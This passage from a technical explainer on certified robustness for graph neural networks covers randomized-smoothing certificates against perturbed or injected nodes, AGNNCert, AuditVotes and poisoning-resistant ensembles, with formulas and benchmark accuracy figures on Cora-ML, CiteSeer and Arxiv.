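$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} > 2\Delta$$

where p_first and p_second are the two classes' shares of the vote. Even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee if Δ is 0.5 or more.

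For one perturbed node with a single path of q edges to the target,

$$\Delta = (1-p_d)^q\,(1-p_a)$$

In one setting for Cora-ML, each edge is deleted with probability p_d = 0.31 and each node is masked with probability p_a = 0.794. An edge therefore survives with probability 0.69, and a node stays unmasked with probability 0.206. A message that has to cross two edges arrives with probability 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.206, or about 0.098. The target is safe if its leading class is at least 20 percentage points ahead of the next class.

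| Perturbed node | Probability of arrival | Lead needed | Most such nodes a guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.206 | 41 points | 1 |
| One hop away, one path | 0.142 | 28 points | 4 |
| Two hops away, one path | 0.098 | 20 points | 6 |

The last column assumes a unanimous vote and combines the nodes with the formula Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…, which treats their paths as independent. If the paths share edges, the true probability is lower than the formula gives, so the guarantee still holds. Extra paths raise the probability, so a node two hops away with two separate paths to the target has a Δ of 0.15, slightly more than a neighbour with one path.

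The certificate does not account for how averaging dilutes a change. This is reasonable if features can take any value, because a large enough value still has an effect after averaging. For binary word features it is pessimistic, since one false paper among 100 neighbours may hardly affect the target.

In the experiments, guarantees were also stronger against more distant attackers. An attention network with the settings above was 79% accurate on Cora-ML. Part of this accuracy came from an extra connection that carries each node's own unmasked features to the output, so the network has no guarantee against changes at the target itself. Removing about 8% of the directed links before classification left fewer paths to intercept, which strengthened the guarantees further while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

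Scholten and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training for these experiments. A network trained with them could memorise their classes without using the graph, so it would appear perfectly robust but be useless on new nodes.

A guarantee that covers more perturbed nodes requires more masking. If the model deletes no edges, covering ten perturbed nodes requires a masking probability above 93%. On Arxiv, a smoothed GCN that deleted 30% of edges and masked 80% of nodes was only 53% accurate. Undefended networks in the injection tests of Ma, Trivedi and Koutra reached about 75% on the same graph, though they used richer text features.

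### Combining the two methods for injected nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines message interception with the condition that all predictions are made on the same altered graph. It covers an attacker who adds nodes with any features but a limited number of edges each, which the 2021 certificate could not handle.

In one CiteSeer test, each injected node could have four edges. The model kept each edge with probability 0.1 and each node with probability 0.2, so a message from an injected neighbour arrived with probability 0.02. If the attacker attaches 35 injected nodes to one target, at least one message arrives in more than half of the random versions, and the guarantee fails. Separate certificates therefore covered all targets when there were 20 injected nodes and none when there were 50.

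With 140 injected nodes, the attacker has 560 edges, enough to attach 35 nodes to each of only 16 targets. That would leave the predictions for the other 84 of the 100 test targets unchanged. The collective certificate covered 81.2%, slightly below this rough estimate, because targets with a narrower lead need fewer messages to change. With 20 injected nodes it covered 97%, slightly less than separate certificates did, because its calculation also allows fractions. The two kinds of certificate can be used together with almost no extra computation.

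### Models that use the whole graph

In a graph transformer, every node is in every receptive field, so the 2021 method gains nothing, even if training has made each prediction depend mostly on nearby nodes. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by using different noise for different predictions. For each target or group of targets, the model adds little noise to the nearby inputs that matter most, which preserves accuracy, and more noise to distant inputs, which limits the effect of changes there.

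The resulting certificate gives each change a weight instead of counting it as inside or outside a receptive field. Prediction n is safe as long as

$$\sum_d w^{(n)}_d\,\lvert x'_d - x_d\rvert^p < \eta^{(n)}$$

where x_d and x′_d are the original and altered values of input d. The weight w_d^(n) is smaller where the noise is stronger, η^(n) is the target's threshold, and p sets how the size of a change counts. A program much like the earlier one then finds the attacker's best single set of changes. If all weights are either zero or one fixed number, the 2021 certificate for smoothed models is a special case.

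Suppose two targets each have a guarantee with a threshold of 4. A unit change near one target counts as 1 for that target and 0.25 for the other. Breaking both guarantees then requires a total change of at least 6.4, split evenly between the two targets. If every change counted fully for both, a total of 4 would be enough. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues report higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier certificates in image segmentation and node classification.

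### Guarantees since 2025

Random sampling leaves a small chance, often set at 1%, that a guarantee is wrong. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids this by dividing the graph into fixed subgraphs and having a network vote once on each. Its stronger version treats each edge as two directed links and puts all of a node's outgoing links into one subgraph. A false feature can then reach other nodes only in that subgraph, so it changes at most one vote about any other node, however many neighbours the altered node has.

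About 70% of test nodes had correct predictions that were guaranteed not to change even if an attacker arbitrarily altered 200 nodes and edges in total. The method also ran on a shopping network of 2 million nodes.

This guarantee makes little use of the graph. Each change can shift the lead by two votes, so a prediction needs a lead of 400 votes to withstand 200 changes, which requires at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with four neighbours receives messages in at most four of them. In the others, the network classifies it from its own features alone.

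A network without edges is an important comparison because, once training is over, a change at one node cannot affect its predictions for any other node. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such a network, trained on the labels of 30% of the nodes.

| Network | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
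| No edges | 74.0% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 73.1% |
| GCN | 78.8% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 83.7% |

A certified accuracy below the first row has little practical value, since ignoring the graph would give a better guarantee. On CiteSeer, even the unattacked GCN's accuracy is below that row. Gosch and colleagues found that PGNNCert, the poisoning certificate that Li, Pang and colleagues published in 2025, had a certified accuracy below the edge-free network's accuracy on every dataset they tested. They did not test AGNNCert, but its 70% should also be compared with the edge-free network's accuracy.

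*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much accuracy a model loses when it uses random smoothing to protect against added edges. This smoothing works by adding random edges to the graph. In a graph of 2,110 papers, adding each missing edge with probability 0.1 gives every paper about 211 false neighbours, compared with an average of about 3.5 real ones, so the original signal almost disappears.

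AuditVotes first removes edges between papers with dissimilar features, then ignores votes in which the network has low confidence. The AuditVotes paper proves that the guarantee still holds after both steps. On CiteSeer, with an attacker who could add up to 20 edges, certified accuracy rose from 14.7%, roughly what guessing would give, to 72.6%. The higher figure is only about two points above that of the edge-free network in the table, and the two tests used different training data. The certificate covers only changes to edges. An attacker who could also change features might influence which edges the first step removes.

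Voting certificates apply to the voting model, not to the original network, and they need classes to vote on, which a forecast of traffic speed doesn't have. For a network that predicts power flows among other things, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) instead computes a region that contains every output the network could produce when each node feature changes by at most a set amount. The largest power grid in its tests, IEEE-118, has 118 nodes, far fewer than most social or citation networks.

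### Guarantees that survive retraining

Apart from PGNNCert, the certificates above assume fixed weights, so they no longer hold once the operator retrains the model on altered data.

Gosch and colleagues provide guarantees that hold when a network is retrained on false labels or edges. They divide the labels, the edges or both among k groups, train a separate network on each group, and have the networks vote on each prediction. A false label or edge belongs to only one group, so it can change only one network's vote. The guarantee covers at most k/2 changes.

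Simply dividing the data leaves each network with too little to learn from. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each has only about ten labels, and the networks' combined accuracy falls to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues therefore let each network extend its share. Labels spread to neighbouring nodes, and the network then labels the nodes it is most confident about. When edges are scarce, it connects nodes that it confidently places in the same class. In tests with three kinds of network, this raised accuracy on unaltered data to about 80% when only the labels were divided, 76% when only the edges were, and 67% when both were. The method helps when at least 60% of edges join nodes of the same class.

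The label certificate also works on Arxiv, but the edge certificate can't run on a graph that large because creating the new edges takes too much computation. It is unknown how close the guarantees are to the true limits. An attack designed for an ordinary GCN hardly affected the combined model, but nobody has built an attack aimed at the voting scheme itself.

The method assumes that all features are correct. According to Gosch and colleagues, earlier certificates for training on false features hold only for infinitely wide networks, and PGNNCert's feature guarantee applies only to classifying whole graphs. That leaves no useful guarantee for a common error, in which a false feature at one node stays in the data while an ordinary node classifier is retrained.
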